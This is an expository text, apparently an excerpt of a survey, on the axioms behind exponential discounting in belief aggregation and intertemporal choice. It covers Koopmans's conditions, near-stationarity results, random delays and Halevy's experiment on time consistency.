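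A sliding window changes the engineer's belief even more abruptly. With a two-hour window, she starts with the reading and the oil test, and her belief is (0.333, 0.567, 0.1). An hour later the oil test has dropped out of the window, and her belief jumps to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

These changes can be justified, though they look irrational. In most of Karhade's data, the longer a fact had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced in the next unit of time. If the engineer's signals go out of date like this, and she weights each by the probability that it is still current, the weights of two signals should become more nearly equal as the signals age. Stationarity is right for an engineer who weights signals this way only if the hazard is constant, so it is not an independent argument that the hazard is constant.

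Exponential weights are not the only way to keep a belief from changing during a wait. Cormode, Shkapenyuk and colleagues (2009), in *Forward decay*, object that the usual decay functions measure age backwards from the present, so every item's age keeps changing. They propose measuring forwards from a fixed starting point instead. Suppose the engineer starts work at 6 a.m. and weights each signal by the square of the number of hours from then until it arrives. Signals that arrive after one, two and three hours get factors of 1, 4 and 9. Those factors never change, so her belief stays the same however long she waits.

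The theorem does not cover this rule because the rule depends on when the signals arrived, not only on their ages. If the same three signals arrived ten hours later, their factors would be 121, 144 and 169, which are much closer in proportion. In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's model, the agent's belief depends only on the signals and their ages, so two engineers with the same signals at the same ages must agree, whatever the time of day. Exponential weights follow from this assumption together with stationarity. Someone who rejects exponential weighting but dislikes beliefs that drift could reasonably give up this assumption and keep stationarity, though they would then have to justify their starting point.

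### One discount factor, which can exceed 1

Every signal has the same discount factor. If some kinds of information went out of date faster than others, which would often be more natural, the ratio of their weights would change as both aged, and the belief would not be stationary. An oil test can have a higher intrinsic weight than a vibration reading, and so count for more at the same age, but both weights must decay at the same rate.

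The proof does not show that q is less than 1. If q is 2, a signal's weight doubles every hour, and among equally trustworthy signals that arrive once an hour, the first keeps more than half the total weight however many follow it. An engineer who weights signals this way still satisfies every condition. Ruling this out requires a separate assumption that making one signal older, while leaving the others alone, reduces its share. That assumption is plausible for polls and for machines that wear out, but not for a deteriorating sensor.

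A signal on its own has its full effect at any age. If the engineer's only information is a vibration reading from last year, she still gives fault 1 a probability of 80 per cent. This holds for any q, because stationarity also applies to sets of one signal. More generally, exponential weighting in a normalised average never makes the engineer less sure as time passes. It only shifts her beliefs towards newer signals when there are any. After a thousand hours without a new signal, her three signals still lead to (0.411, 0.411, 0.178), although the machine may well have changed by then.

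### A prior that does not age

An agent who wants old evidence to lose its force needs a belief to return to. The obvious candidate is a prior, the belief she held before receiving any signals. Suppose the engineer starts by thinking the three faults equally likely, and includes this prior in the average with a weight of 1 that never changes. The signals have a discount factor of 0.5 per hour, and their weights add up to 1.125 as before. Her belief is then

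$$\frac{1\times(0.333,\,0.333,\,0.333)+1.125\times(0.411,\,0.411,\,0.178)}{1+1.125}\approx(0.375,\,0.375,\,0.251)$$

Ten hours later the signals' total weight has fallen to about 0.001, and her belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to three decimal places. This violates stationarity, though it seems a sensible response to ten hours of silence. A fixed prior is compatible with stationarity only if age makes no difference or the signals agree with the prior.

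Averaging also fails if the engineer adds the prior to every set of signals. She gives fault 3 a probability of 25.6 per cent with the prior and the reading, and the same probability with the prior and the oil test. With the prior and both signals she gives it 21.7 per cent, although averaging requires 25.6 per cent. The difference arises because each of the separate beliefs includes the prior, whereas the combined belief includes it only once. Treating the prior as one more signal, which belongs to some sets and not others, restores averaging. It does not restore stationarity, because this signal never gets older.

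Gilboa and Schmeidler met the same double counting when they studied how a person ranks theories given data. *Inductive inference* (2003) derives rankings by likelihood from a set of conditions, one of which is much like averaging. If each of two databases makes one theory at least as plausible as another, the two combined must do so too. *Simplicity and likelihood* (2010) adds a fixed starting score for each theory, which can represent its simplicity or the logarithm of its prior probability. A simple theory can then rank higher on each database separately, while a more complicated theory that fits both slightly better ranks higher on the two combined. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced the condition with a weaker one that compares only different ways of dividing the same observations.

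The engineer can have a prior and keep Proposition 1 in two ways. She can let the prior age like everything else, which makes it her oldest signal, and newer ones soon outweigh it. Or she can build it into the belief that each signal produces alone. For example, if a weak reading moves her only from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the prior has already had its effect. Averaging several such beliefs keeps her cautious, but she stays equally cautious forever. Neither method lets her belief move back toward the prior as old evidence ages while she waits, because stationarity forbids that change.

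### Ages that are not whole numbers

Real signals can be forty minutes old. Let d(t) be the factor by which age t multiplies a signal's weight, where t can now be any number from zero upwards. Only ratios matter, so d(0) can be set to 1. If adding s to both ages leaves the ratio between a signal of age t and a fresh one unchanged, then d(s+t)/d(s) = d(t)/d(0), or

$$d(s+t)=d(s)\,d(t)$$

This has the same form as the condition on gaps, and it determines d at every fraction. Two half-hours make an hour, so d(1/2) squared must equal d(1), which is q. So d(1/2) is the square root of q. The same reasoning shows that d(t) is q to the power of t for every fraction t.

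The equation alone does not determine the weight at an age such as √2 hours, because no whole number of such intervals adds up to a whole number of hours. In 1905 Georg Hamel used the axiom of choice to show that the equation also has non-exponential solutions. Their weights exceed every limit within any range of ages, however short, and nobody can write down a formula for one.

Very mild assumptions exclude these solutions. The weight only has to be continuous at one age, or stay below some limit over some interval. The most natural assumption is probably that a signal never gains weight as it ages. Under that assumption, if q is 0.5, the factor at √2 hours must lie between 0.374 and 0.376, the factors at 1.42 and 1.41 hours. Fractions closer to √2 narrow the range until only 0.5 to the power of √2 remains.

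Continuity does not help, however, if the belief has to stay the same only when the engineer waits a whole number of hours. The condition is then d(t+1) = q d(t), and its solutions are

$$d(t)=q^{t}\,p(t)$$

where p is any positive function that repeats every hour. A simple case arises when software rounds each age down to a whole number of hours before halving the weight. Signals that are 54 and 66 minutes old then have factors of 1 and 0.5. After another hour the factors are 0.5 and 0.25, and the ratio is the same. After only half an hour, though, the signals are 84 and 96 minutes old, both have a factor of 0.5, and the belief has changed. The periodic factor can also be smooth. With q = 0.5 and p(t) = 1 + 0.05 sin(2πt), the weight is continuous and falls steadily, but it is not exponential.

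This matters for the version of the theorem in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, where the agent combines experts instead of signals. There Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi allow an expert's age to be any non-negative real number, but their definition of stationarity requires invariance only under whole-number shifts. They conclude that the weights must be q to the power of t, but the rounding rule is a counterexample. The restriction to whole numbers may well be an oversight, since they define the shift itself for any non-negative real number. Even with that corrected, the proposition would need an assumption such as continuity to exclude Hamel's solutions. Their original version avoids both problems because all its ages are whole numbers.

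The similarity weights in the physician's case need not follow any particular curve, and Billot and colleagues mention that the weights need not even be symmetric. Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004) had already included the missing assumption in *Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function*, where they looked for conditions that would determine the curve. Their agent uses the same kind of similarity-weighted average to predict a number, such as a price. Under their ray invariance condition, if all the past cases lie on one ray that starts at the new case, moving them all outwards by the same distance leaves the prediction unchanged. Time is the simplest example, because every past signal lies on a single ray that starts at the present.

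Ray invariance makes the weights exponential at rational distances. Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume that a case loses influence as it moves further out along a ray. This monotonicity condition extends the exponential form to all distances and makes the weights fall. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi leave out this assumption about recency. Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler take the weighted average as given, so they need no richness condition even though their predictions all lie on a line.

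The invariance is reasonable only when all the data are on one side of the time being estimated. Suppose the engineer wants to fill in a missing reading for noon from readings at 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. Moving both an hour later puts one at noon and the other at 2 p.m., and her estimate ought to change.

### Adding log-likelihoods

Multiplying the likelihoods of independent clues is the same as adding their logarithms, and the engineer can discount old signals by multiplying each logarithm by d(t). If she begins with no preference between two faults i and j, the logarithm of the odds between them is

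$$\sum_x d(\text{age of }x)\,\ell_{ij}(x)$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of how many times more probable signal x is under fault i than under fault j. Unlike an average, this sum has no divisor to cancel a common factor.

Stationarity therefore rules out discounting. A single signal that makes fault 1 eight times as probable as either of the others gives the belief (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If an hour's delay halves the logarithm of these odds, the odds fall from 8 to the square root of 8, or about 2.8, and the belief becomes (0.586, 0.207, 0.207). After ten hours it is almost exactly even. The belief stays the same only if d(t+c) = d(t) for every delay c, so that a signal's age has no effect.

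A weaker requirement is that waiting should not change how the engineer ranks the faults by probability. Exponential weights satisfy this because a delay of c multiplies every sum by the same positive number, q^c. If q is below 1, all the odds move towards even without crossing it. An engineer who always repairs the most probable fault would therefore never change her choice just because she waited, but one who calls in a specialist whenever her confidence is below 50 per cent might change hers.

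Exponential weights are also the only ones that preserve the ranking, provided she can receive any number of independent signals of each kind. Suppose the signals favouring fault 1 are all of one age and those favouring fault 2 are all of another. If waiting changed the ratio between the weights at those ages, it would reverse the ranking of the two faults for some numbers of signals on each side. So the ratio between any two weights must stay the same however long she waits, as it had to for averaging.

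A fixed prior also breaks this invariance. Suppose past repairs suggest that fault 2 is twice as common as fault 1, and a fresh test favours fault 1 by 8 to 1, so the overall odds are 4 to 1 for fault 1. If the logarithm of the test's likelihood ratio halves every hour while the prior stays the same, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1 after one hour and favour fault 2 after two. The fixed scores that Gilboa and Schmeidler give theories for simplicity would have the same effect on discounted data. A complicated theory that ranked above a simpler one because it fitted the data better would fall below it as the data aged, even if no observation had counted against it.

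The engineer can recover full stationarity by dividing the discounted weights by their total, which turns the sum into geometric pooling. The pooled log-odds are then a weighted average, and Theorem 1 applies to averages of any vectors, so the proof works for log-odds as well as for probabilities. With q = 0.5, her three signals have weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and geometric pooling gives exactly (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), whether the signals are 1, 2 and 3 hours old or 11, 12 and 13.

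## Exponential discounting of future outcomes

Economists had an exponential formula for future outcomes long before anyone derived one for beliefs. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937, in a five-page article, without claiming that it was true or wise. According to Frederick and colleagues, he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a quantity, and denied that it had any connection with welfare. Other economists adopted it quickly, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. In symbols, a person's discounted utility from a plan is

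$$u(x_1)+q\,u(x_2)+q^2\,u(x_3)+\dots$$

where x₁ is what she consumes in the first period, x₂ in the second, and so on. The utility function u turns one period's consumption into a number.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for an argument leading to such a formula. He showed that a few simple conditions on how someone ranks plans for an infinite future imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. His proof had technical gaps, some of which remained when he returned to the subject in 1972. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, closed them.

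### Koopmans's conditions

Suppose a saver is deciding how much to spend each year, for an unlimited number of years. A programme lists how much she spends in each year. She can rank any two programmes, and her ranking is transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Bleichrodt and colleagues add six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the saver |
|---|---|
| Initial-tradeoff independence | If she prefers spending 30 and then 20 to spending 20 and then 35, with the same later years after both, she still does when different later years follow both |
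| Stationarity | If two programmes begin with the same spending, removing that year and moving everything else one year earlier does not change which she prefers |
| Sensitivity | In at least one programme, a change to the first year alone makes a difference to her |
| Continuity | Among programmes that become constant after a given year, small changes in spending never make her ranking jump |
| Constant-equivalence | For every programme, there is a constant level of spending that she likes exactly as much |
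| Tail robustness | If she prefers a programme to spending b every year, she still does if she switches to b in any sufficiently late year; the same holds if she likes it less than b |

When her ranking covers every programme that eventually becomes constant, she satisfies the conditions if and only if she ranks programmes by discounted utility, with a continuous utility function u and one discount factor between 0 and 1. Her ranking determines the discount factor uniquely, and it determines u up to the choice of zero and unit.

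Stationarity here concerns the choices she makes today between plans that start sooner or later, not whether she will still agree with those choices when the time comes.

Initial-tradeoff independence, like averaging in the theorem about beliefs, stops the items from interacting. It is hard to believe as a description of people because, together with stationarity, it implies that a choice between Thai and Italian food tonight should not depend on what the diner ate last night. Frederick and colleagues, who use this example, report that Samuelson expected yesterday's wine to affect how he traded wine against milk today, and that Koopmans did not claim much realism for the assumption. It is easier to accept for yearly budgets than for dinners, although a saver who has got used to an expensive house would still violate it.

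### From a ranking to a weighted sum

The proof first shows that the saver adds up a separate value for each year. A group of years is separable if, when two programmes are the same in all other years, her preference between them does not depend on what happens in those other years. Initial-tradeoff independence makes the first two years separable. Stationarity means that putting a common year in front of both programmes does not change her preference, so years 2 and 3 are separable too, as are years 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also makes the group of all years from year 2 onwards separable, and the group from year 3 onwards.

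These groups overlap. A theorem that William Gorman published in 1968 shows that, given continuity and at least three years that matter, overlapping separable groups make every group of years separable. The saver's ranking then takes the form

$$V_1(x_1)+V_2(x_2)+V_3(x_3)+\dots$$

for programmes that eventually become constant, with one last term for the constant part. At this stage, each year could still have a completely different function.

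Suppose two programmes begin with the same spending. The saver compares the rest of them using V₂, V₃, V₄ and so on. If the remainders started now, she would use V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and stationarity means that she would rank them the same way. Two sums of this kind give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So each year's function is the same positive number q times the previous year's. Writing u for V₁ gives Samuelson's formula.

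*A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Anchugina, 2015) uses a finite number of periods and lets each outcome be a lottery, so a weighted sum follows directly from a standard theorem on expected utility. The last step, from a weighted sum to exponential weights, is easiest to see with three periods. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.8 and w. If two plans have the same first period, only the weights 0.8 and w affect which is preferred. If they have the same last period, only 1 and 0.8 matter. Under stationarity, both pairs of weights must represent the same preferences, so they are proportional and w = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

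Hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 fail this test. With these weights, the saver would choose 1 unit of utility in the first period over 1.7 units in the second, which are worth 0.85 to her. If both came one period later, they would be worth 0.5 and 0.567, and she would choose the 1.7 units.

In *Characterization of stationary preferences in a continuous time framework*, Hara (2016) adapted the conditions of Bleichrodt and colleagues to consumption that varies continuously over time and again obtained exponential discounting.

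### Where impatience comes from

An engineer who combines signals can have a discount factor above 1, but Koopmans's saver cannot. The difference comes from the infinite future. Let R(c) be the value of spending c every year forever. This programme consists of one year at c followed by the same programme a year later, so

$$R(c)=u(c)+q\,R(c)$$

If q were 1, u(c) would have to be 0 for every c, and no year's spending would matter to her. Sensitivity rules this out. For any other q, R(c) equals u(c)/(1 − q). If q is above 1, R(c) gets smaller as u(c) gets larger.

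Bleichrodt and colleagues illustrate the result with cake and bread. Suppose q is 2, a day of cake has a utility of 1, and a day of bread has a utility of 0. Ten days of cake followed by bread forever are worth 1,023, but cake forever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The agent therefore prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread forever to cake forever. Tail robustness rules out this combination, so q must be below 1.

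None of this happens in a finite plan, so Anchugina has to assume impatience separately. If a is better than b, the agent prefers a now and b one period later to b now and a one period later. This gives (1 − q)(u(a) − u(b)) > 0, and so q < 1. Without the assumption, q could be any positive number.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* presents Koopmans's result as a defence of discounting in social planning. It argues that without discounting, a planner could justify starving one generation to improve the lives of all later ones very slightly, because the infinite future would outweigh any finite loss. On this reading, sensitivity is an ethical condition that protects the first generation.

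This defence depends on which programmes the planner has to rank. If every programme eventually settled at the same level of consumption, she could set q to 1, add up the finite number of differences from that level, and satisfy stationarity, independence and sensitivity. Setting q to 1 fails only when she must also compare different levels that last forever. Someone who wants to weight all generations equally could therefore refuse to rank some infinite programmes instead of discounting. Frederick and colleagues point out that Koopmans did not argue that his conditions were ethically plausible.

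### A hidden limit on utility

Koopmans originally applied his conditions to every possible programme, without foreseeing that the discounted sum would be infinite for some of them. Suppose q is 0.5, utility equals spending, and the saver spends 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each year then adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit.

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that Koopmans could not allow programmes with an infinite total. Any such programme must rank above all those with finite totals. Koopmans assumed that the numbers representing the ranking filled an interval without gaps, so the finite programmes would occupy the lower part of this interval and the infinite ones the upper part. The lower part has no highest point, since the saver can always improve a finite programme by spending more in the first year. The upper part has no lowest point, since she can make an infinite programme slightly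 worse by spending a little less in one year. An interval cannot divide in this way, because the dividing point would have to be either the highest point of the lower part or the lowest point of the upper part. There can therefore be no infinite programmes, so utility must have an upper limit.

This rules out some of the most common utility functions in economics, including u(x) = x and the square root of x. Koopmans had claimed his result only for bounded programmes, but he speculated that he could drop that restriction. The example shows that his other conditions would still have kept utility bounded. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of expected utility had the same flaw, which Peter Fishburn later discovered.

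Constant-equivalence and tail robustness solve the problem because a programme satisfies both exactly when its discounted utility is finite. The saver can therefore have any continuous utility function, as long as she ranks only programmes that satisfy both conditions. The conditions refer only to her preferences, whereas an earlier repair by Hübner and Suck decided which programmes to include by using q and u, which the theorem is supposed to derive.

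The restriction matters in practice when consumption grows. Suppose the saver's ranking includes programmes in which spending grows by 3 per cent a year forever, and multiplying all spending by the same number never changes her preferences. Her utility function is then a power of spending, and q times 1.03 raised to that power must be below 1. This means q must be below about 0.971 if utility equals spending, and below about 0.985 if utility is the square root of spending.

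### One outcome at one date

People often face simpler choices, such as 100 euros now or 180 euros in two years. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, considered preferences over single outcomes with dates. Their conditions are a complete and transitive ranking, a preference for larger amounts and for getting positive amounts sooner, continuity, and stationarity. An agent who meets them prefers x after a delay of t to y after a delay of s whenever

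$$q^t u(x)>q^s u(y)$$

The lecture notes *Intertemporal preferences* prove this for whole-number delays. Let f(x) be the amount now that the agent likes as much as x one year from now. By stationarity, x in two years is as good as f(x) in one year, which is as good as f(f(x)) now. Each further year of delay applies f once more. The proof then uses a utility function u constructed so that u(f(x)) = q u(x) for a chosen number q. Each year of delay therefore multiplies utility by q.

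This construction works for any q between 0 and 1. Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, give the formula for moving from one discount factor to another. If q and u fit an agent's choices, so do any other factor q′ and the utility function

$$v(x)=u(x)^{\ln q'/\ln q}$$

The new value of every dated outcome is the old value raised to the same positive power, which never changes the order of positive numbers. The table shows three payments in euros under three versions of the same preferences.

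| Payment | q = 0.5, u = x | q = 0.25, u = x² | q = 0.9, u = x to the power of 0.152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 now | 40 | 1,600 | 1.752 |
| 100 in one year | 50 | 2,500 | 1.812 |
| 180 in two years | 45 | 2,025 | 1.784 |

In every version, the agent likes 100 in one year best and 40 now least, so we cannot tell from any choice between single payments whether her discount factor is 0.25 or 0.9.

Fixing q does not fully determine u when delays are whole numbers. In the construction, u can follow any continuous increasing curve between the largest amount and the immediate amount that is as good as receiving the largest amount a year later. This is the same freedom as the repeating factor that remains when beliefs are invariant only to whole-hour shifts.

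Transitivity is essential here. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, drop it and obtain a more general rule, in which the discount for waiting can be any suitable function of the two dates. Suppose an agent divides the later payment by 1 + gap, where the gap is the number of years between the two payments. She is indifferent between 100 now and 200 in one year, and between 200 in one year and 400 in two. But in a direct comparison she strictly prefers 400 in two years to 100 now, since 300 in two years would be enough to make her indifferent. Her choices are stationary, because the dates matter only through the gap, but they are not transitive.

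If preferences are transitive, the factor for a two-year gap must be the square of the factor for one year. A third signal put the same constraint on the engineer's gap rule. Ok and Masatlioglu don't find it very odd to violate transitivity. They give the example of someone who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. This person will wait a second week for an extra $50 but won't wait two weeks for an extra $150.

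### What identifies the discount factor

We can no longer change q freely once we consider choices between streams of payments. Suppose the agent in the table chooses between 45 now and a stream of 30 now and 40 in one year. With q = 0.5 and u = x, the stream is worth 30 + 20 = 50, so she takes the stream. With q = 0.25 and u = x², the stream is worth 900 + 400 = 1,300 and the single payment is worth 2,025, so she takes the 45. The two versions predict the same choice between any two single payments but different choices here, because raising each term of a sum to a power is not the same as raising the whole sum to that power.

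Streams also let an observer measure q without knowing u in advance. Suppose a saver is just willing to accept a certain cut in her year 3 spending in return for raising her year 1 spending from 10 to 20, and is just willing to accept the same cut for raising it from 20 to 35. The two increases must then be worth the same to her, so we can count each as one step of utility. If she is also just willing to drop from 35 to 10 in year 2 in return for going from 10 to 20 in year 1, then one step in year 1 is worth two steps in year 2, and q is 0.5.

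Signals are simpler because the engineer's belief from each signal alone is already known. That belief does not depend on the signal's age, so it does not help determine q. Her beliefs from one pair of signals, first at equal ages and then an hour apart, are enough to determine q.

Even a correctly identified discount factor can be a misleading measure of impatience. Benoît and Ok compare two people who must each spread a fixed sum over an infinite future. One has a higher discount factor and a utility equal to spending, while the other has a lower factor and a utility equal to the square root of spending. Suppose the sum is 100 euros, it earns no interest, and the factors are 0.95 and 0.8. The first person spends everything in the first year, because discounting makes a euro worth most then. The second spends only 36 euros in the first year, because the square root makes her prefer to smooth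 her spending. An observer would probably guess that the second person had the higher discount factor.

### Rich outcomes and rich beliefs

The theorem for streams and the theorem for signals both require variety, but of different kinds. The saver's outcomes can all lie on a line, as amounts of money do, but the line must have no gaps, so that a small change in one year can exactly offset a change in another. More generally, Bleichrodt and colleagues require the set of outcomes to be connected (roughly, all in one piece). The engineer can have as few as three signals, but the beliefs they produce must not all lie on a line.

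The cases differ because the saver supplies only a ranking, whereas the engineer supplies probabilities. Suppose each day is either a working day or a day off, with utilities of 0 and 1, and q is below 0.5. A day off today is then worth more than all later days off combined, so the better of two programmes is the one with a day off on the first day they differ. This ranking is the same for q = 0.1 and q = 0.4, and for weights that fall unevenly, as long as each weight is greater than the sum of all later ones. Stationarity therefore holds but does not determine the weights. Intermediate outcomes would determine them by showing what fraction of a day off today is worth as much as a full day off tomorrow.

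The engineer needs no intermediate signals, because her probabilities give the ratios between weights. Richness makes those ratios consistent from one set of signals to another. The saver gets that consistency from separability combined with a ranking of a very large set of programmes.

### Preferences that are almost stationary

Real choices will rarely satisfy stationarity exactly, so it matters whether a small violation could produce a very different discount curve. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study this question for single payments at whole-number delays. They assume the value of a payment is its amount multiplied by a weight d(t), with d(0) = 1. Fixing utility this way also makes the discount factor identifiable.

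Stationarity requires an agent's weights to satisfy d(s + t) = d(s) × d(t). If the ratio of d(s + t) to d(s) × d(t) always stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, then some exponential curve is within a factor of e^ε of the weights at every delay. With ε = 0.05, that is a difference of about 5 per cent. If the agent discounts exponentially but also takes a single extra 5 per cent off anything that is not immediate, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.053, for all positive delays. Her weights stay close to exponential but never become exactly exponential. For hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), the ratio grows without limit, so the result does not apply.

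A different way of limiting the violation gives a stronger conclusion. Let f(t) = 1/d(t), which is the amount the agent would need after a delay of t to make up for giving up 1 euro now. Chambers and Echenique prove that if d falls strictly towards zero and

$$|f(s+t)-f(s)f(t)|\le\Theta$$

for all delays s and t, then discounting is exactly exponential, however large the fixed number Θ is. They rely on a theorem that Baker, Lawrence and Zorzitto published in 1979. Its main idea is to add a third delay, r, and compare different ways of splitting the total. Three applications of the bound give

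$$f(r)\,|f(s+t)-f(s)f(t)|\le(2+f(s))\,\Theta$$

The right-hand side does not depend on r, but f(r) grows without bound as r does, so the inequality can hold for every r only if f(s + t) = f(s)f(t).

The condition is much stricter than it looks. If q is about 0.5 per year, the agent needs about 1,024 euros in ten years to make up for 1 euro now. A Θ of 1 euro then allows an error of only about 0.1 per cent, and even less at longer delays. The agent who takes an extra 5 per cent off all delayed payments breaks this condition, because the same percentage error amounts to more euros as the delay grows. Under hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+t), the error is exactly s × t euros, which also grows without limit. The first result is more useful in practice because people's departures from stationarity are unlikely to shrink as quickly as the second requires.

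Chambers and Echenique also have a continuous-time version, which treats violations of stationarity as errors in timing. Suppose that whenever two equally good payments are postponed by the same amount, changing one of the delays by at most three days would make them equally good again. If no payment loses more than 0.1 per cent of its present value per day, the agent's present values are within about 0.3 per cent of those of an exactly stationary agent.

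### Random dates

Often nobody knows exactly when a payment will arrive. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, extend Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem to a fixed reward x that arrives at a random time T. Their version of stationarity requires that adding the same delay to two options leaves the choice between them unchanged, even if the delay is itself random, as long as it is independent of both arrival times. If the agent also prefers larger and earlier rewards and has continuous preferences, she values each option at

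$$u(x)\,e^{-r\Phi(T)}$$

where Φ(T) is the certain delay that she likes exactly as much as the random one. Stationarity makes these equivalent delays add up. Replacing T by Φ(T) does not change the value of T + D for an independent delay D, and neither does then replacing D by Φ(D), so Φ(T + D) = Φ(T) + Φ(D).

For certain delays, this is ordinary exponential discounting. For random ones, Mu and colleagues prove that Φ must be one of the following quantities or a weighted average of them:

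$$K_a(T)=\frac{1}{a}\ln E\!\left[e^{aT}\right]$$

Here E is the expected value and a can be any number. The mean, the earliest possible time and the latest possible time are limiting cases. An agent who maximises expected discounted utility uses a single negative value of a.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to arrive now or in two years, so the average delay is one year. An expected-utility maximiser with q = 0.5 values it at (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 of an immediate reward, equivalent to a certain delay of about eight months. She therefore prefers the gamble to waiting exactly a year. Another agent could use the positive value a = ln 2 and treat the same gamble as a certain delay of nearly 16 months. Both agents are impatient and stationary, so stationarity does not rule out either one. With the same u, they make identical choices whenever the dates are certain.

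Random dates can also be used to identify a discount factor that cannot be determined from dates known with certainty. The constant r is still arbitrary, because a change in u can offset a change in r, but Φ is unique. If an agent is known to maximise expected discounted utility, an equivalent delay of eight months means that q is about 0.5. If q were 0.9, the equivalent delay would be more than 11 months.

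Many people do not behave like expected-utility maximisers when choosing between options with random delays. Mu and colleagues cite an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which subjects made five such choices, with delays of up to 12 weeks. Only 2.9 per cent always took the riskier option, as expected discounted utility predicts, and 12.4 per cent always took the safer one. The rest chose some of each.

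Stationary preferences can accommodate such mixtures. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to K₁ and K₋₁, with time measured in days. She treats a 1 per cent chance of waiting 100 days, with no wait otherwise, as equivalent to a certain delay of about 48 days, so she would rather wait one day for certain than take that gamble. But she treats a 99 per cent chance of waiting 100 days as equivalent to a certain delay of about 52 days, so she prefers that gamble, with its small chance of no wait, to a certain wait of 99 days.

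## Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

We have to ask Koopmans's saver again later to find out whether she still agrees with her choices. Suppose she gives answers A, B and C to three questions.

- A: on 1 March, what amount on 8 March would be exactly as good as €100 today?
- B: on 1 March, what amount on 5 April would be exactly as good as €100 on 29 March?
- C: on 29 March, what amount on 5 April would be exactly as good as €100 today?

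Stationarity of preferences requires A = B, because question B only postpones both payments by four weeks. Time invariance requires A = C, because both questions compare a payment on the day of choice with one a week later. Time consistency requires B = C, because the payments and their dates are the same and only the day of choice differs. If any two of these equalities hold, so does the third.

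Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved the same for preferences over dated payments in general. Let (x, t) ∼ (y, s), with a subscript τ, mean that at time τ the saver is indifferent between receiving x at time t and y at time s. If she is, the three conditions require the following for any shift c that leaves both payments in the present or future:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{stationarity:}\quad&(x,\,t+c)\sim_{\tau}(y,\,s+c)\\ \text{time invariance:}\quad&(x,\,t+c)\sim_{\tau+c}(y,\,s+c)\\ \text{time consistency:}\quad&(x,\,t)\sim_{\tau+c}(y,\,s)\end{aligned}$$

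Under stationarity, a saver's preference between two dated payments stays the same when both payments are delayed equally. Under time consistency it stays the same when only the day of choice changes, and under time invariance when the payments and the day of choice all move by the same amount. Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose the saver satisfies time invariance and time consistency, and on 1 March is indifferent between €100 that day and €110 a week later. By time invariance, on 29 March she is indifferent between €100 that day and €110 on 5 April. By time consistency, she is also indifferent between those two later payments on 1 March, as stationarity requires. Similarly, stationarity and time consistency give time invariance, because we can delay the payments and then the day of choice. Stationarity and time invariance give time consistency, because we can delay the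 payments and the day of choice together and then move the payments back to their original dates.

So nobody can violate exactly one of the conditions. A saver satisfies all three, one, or none.

### Three ways to satisfy only one

*Weighted Temporal Utility* (Gerber and Rohde, 2013) gives a formula for each way of satisfying a single condition. The table applies these formulas to the three questions. The savers in every row except the hyperbolic one have a weekly discount factor of 0.9.

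| Saver | A | B | C | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, utility equal to the amount | €111.1 | €111.1 | €111.1 | All three |
| Exponential, but by 29 March her utility is the square root of the amount | €111.1 | €111.1 | €123.5 | Stationarity only |
| Hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + 0.1t) after t weeks | €110.0 | €107.1 | €110.0 | Time invariance only |
| Exponential, but money is worth 5 per cent less to her from 1 April | €111.1 | €117.0 | €117.0 | Time consistency only |

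The saver in the last row might be starting a better-paid job on 1 April. She knows this in advance, so she wants more on 5 April whether she is asked early or late. Gerber and Rohde consider such preferences perfectly rational if her forecast is right. The saver with the square root has stationary preferences whenever she is asked, but her tastes change between the two dates and she did not allow for that.

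### What students chose

In most discounting experiments, researchers ask only questions A and B, and treat a difference between the answers as evidence that people will go back on their plans. Halevy asked all three questions in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. On each line of a list, students chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and the line where they switched to the later payment gave their answer. They filled in one list for payments now and in a week, and another for payments in four and five weeks. Four weeks later they chose again between $100 immediately and a later amount. They also completed similar lists with a sooner payment of $10.

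Of the 149 students in the first session, 130 returned for the second. Halevy dropped ten who had switched more than once and three who always chose the later payment, which left 117. Either choice could count for payment in this experiment, so students might have matched their answers to reduce risk. To guard against this, a repeat with 59 usable subjects counted only the final choice; the gap in the repeat was five weeks.

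| Conditions satisfied in the $100 lists | Main experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 56 students were time consistent, and 15 of them did not have stationary preferences. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences. These figures treat answers as equal only if they match exactly. Because the amounts rose in steps of $1, Halevy also counted answers one step apart as equal. By that count, 70 students were consistent, of whom 14 did not have stationary preferences, and 47 were inconsistent, of whom 24 did. Halevy's statement that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences fits this looser count better.

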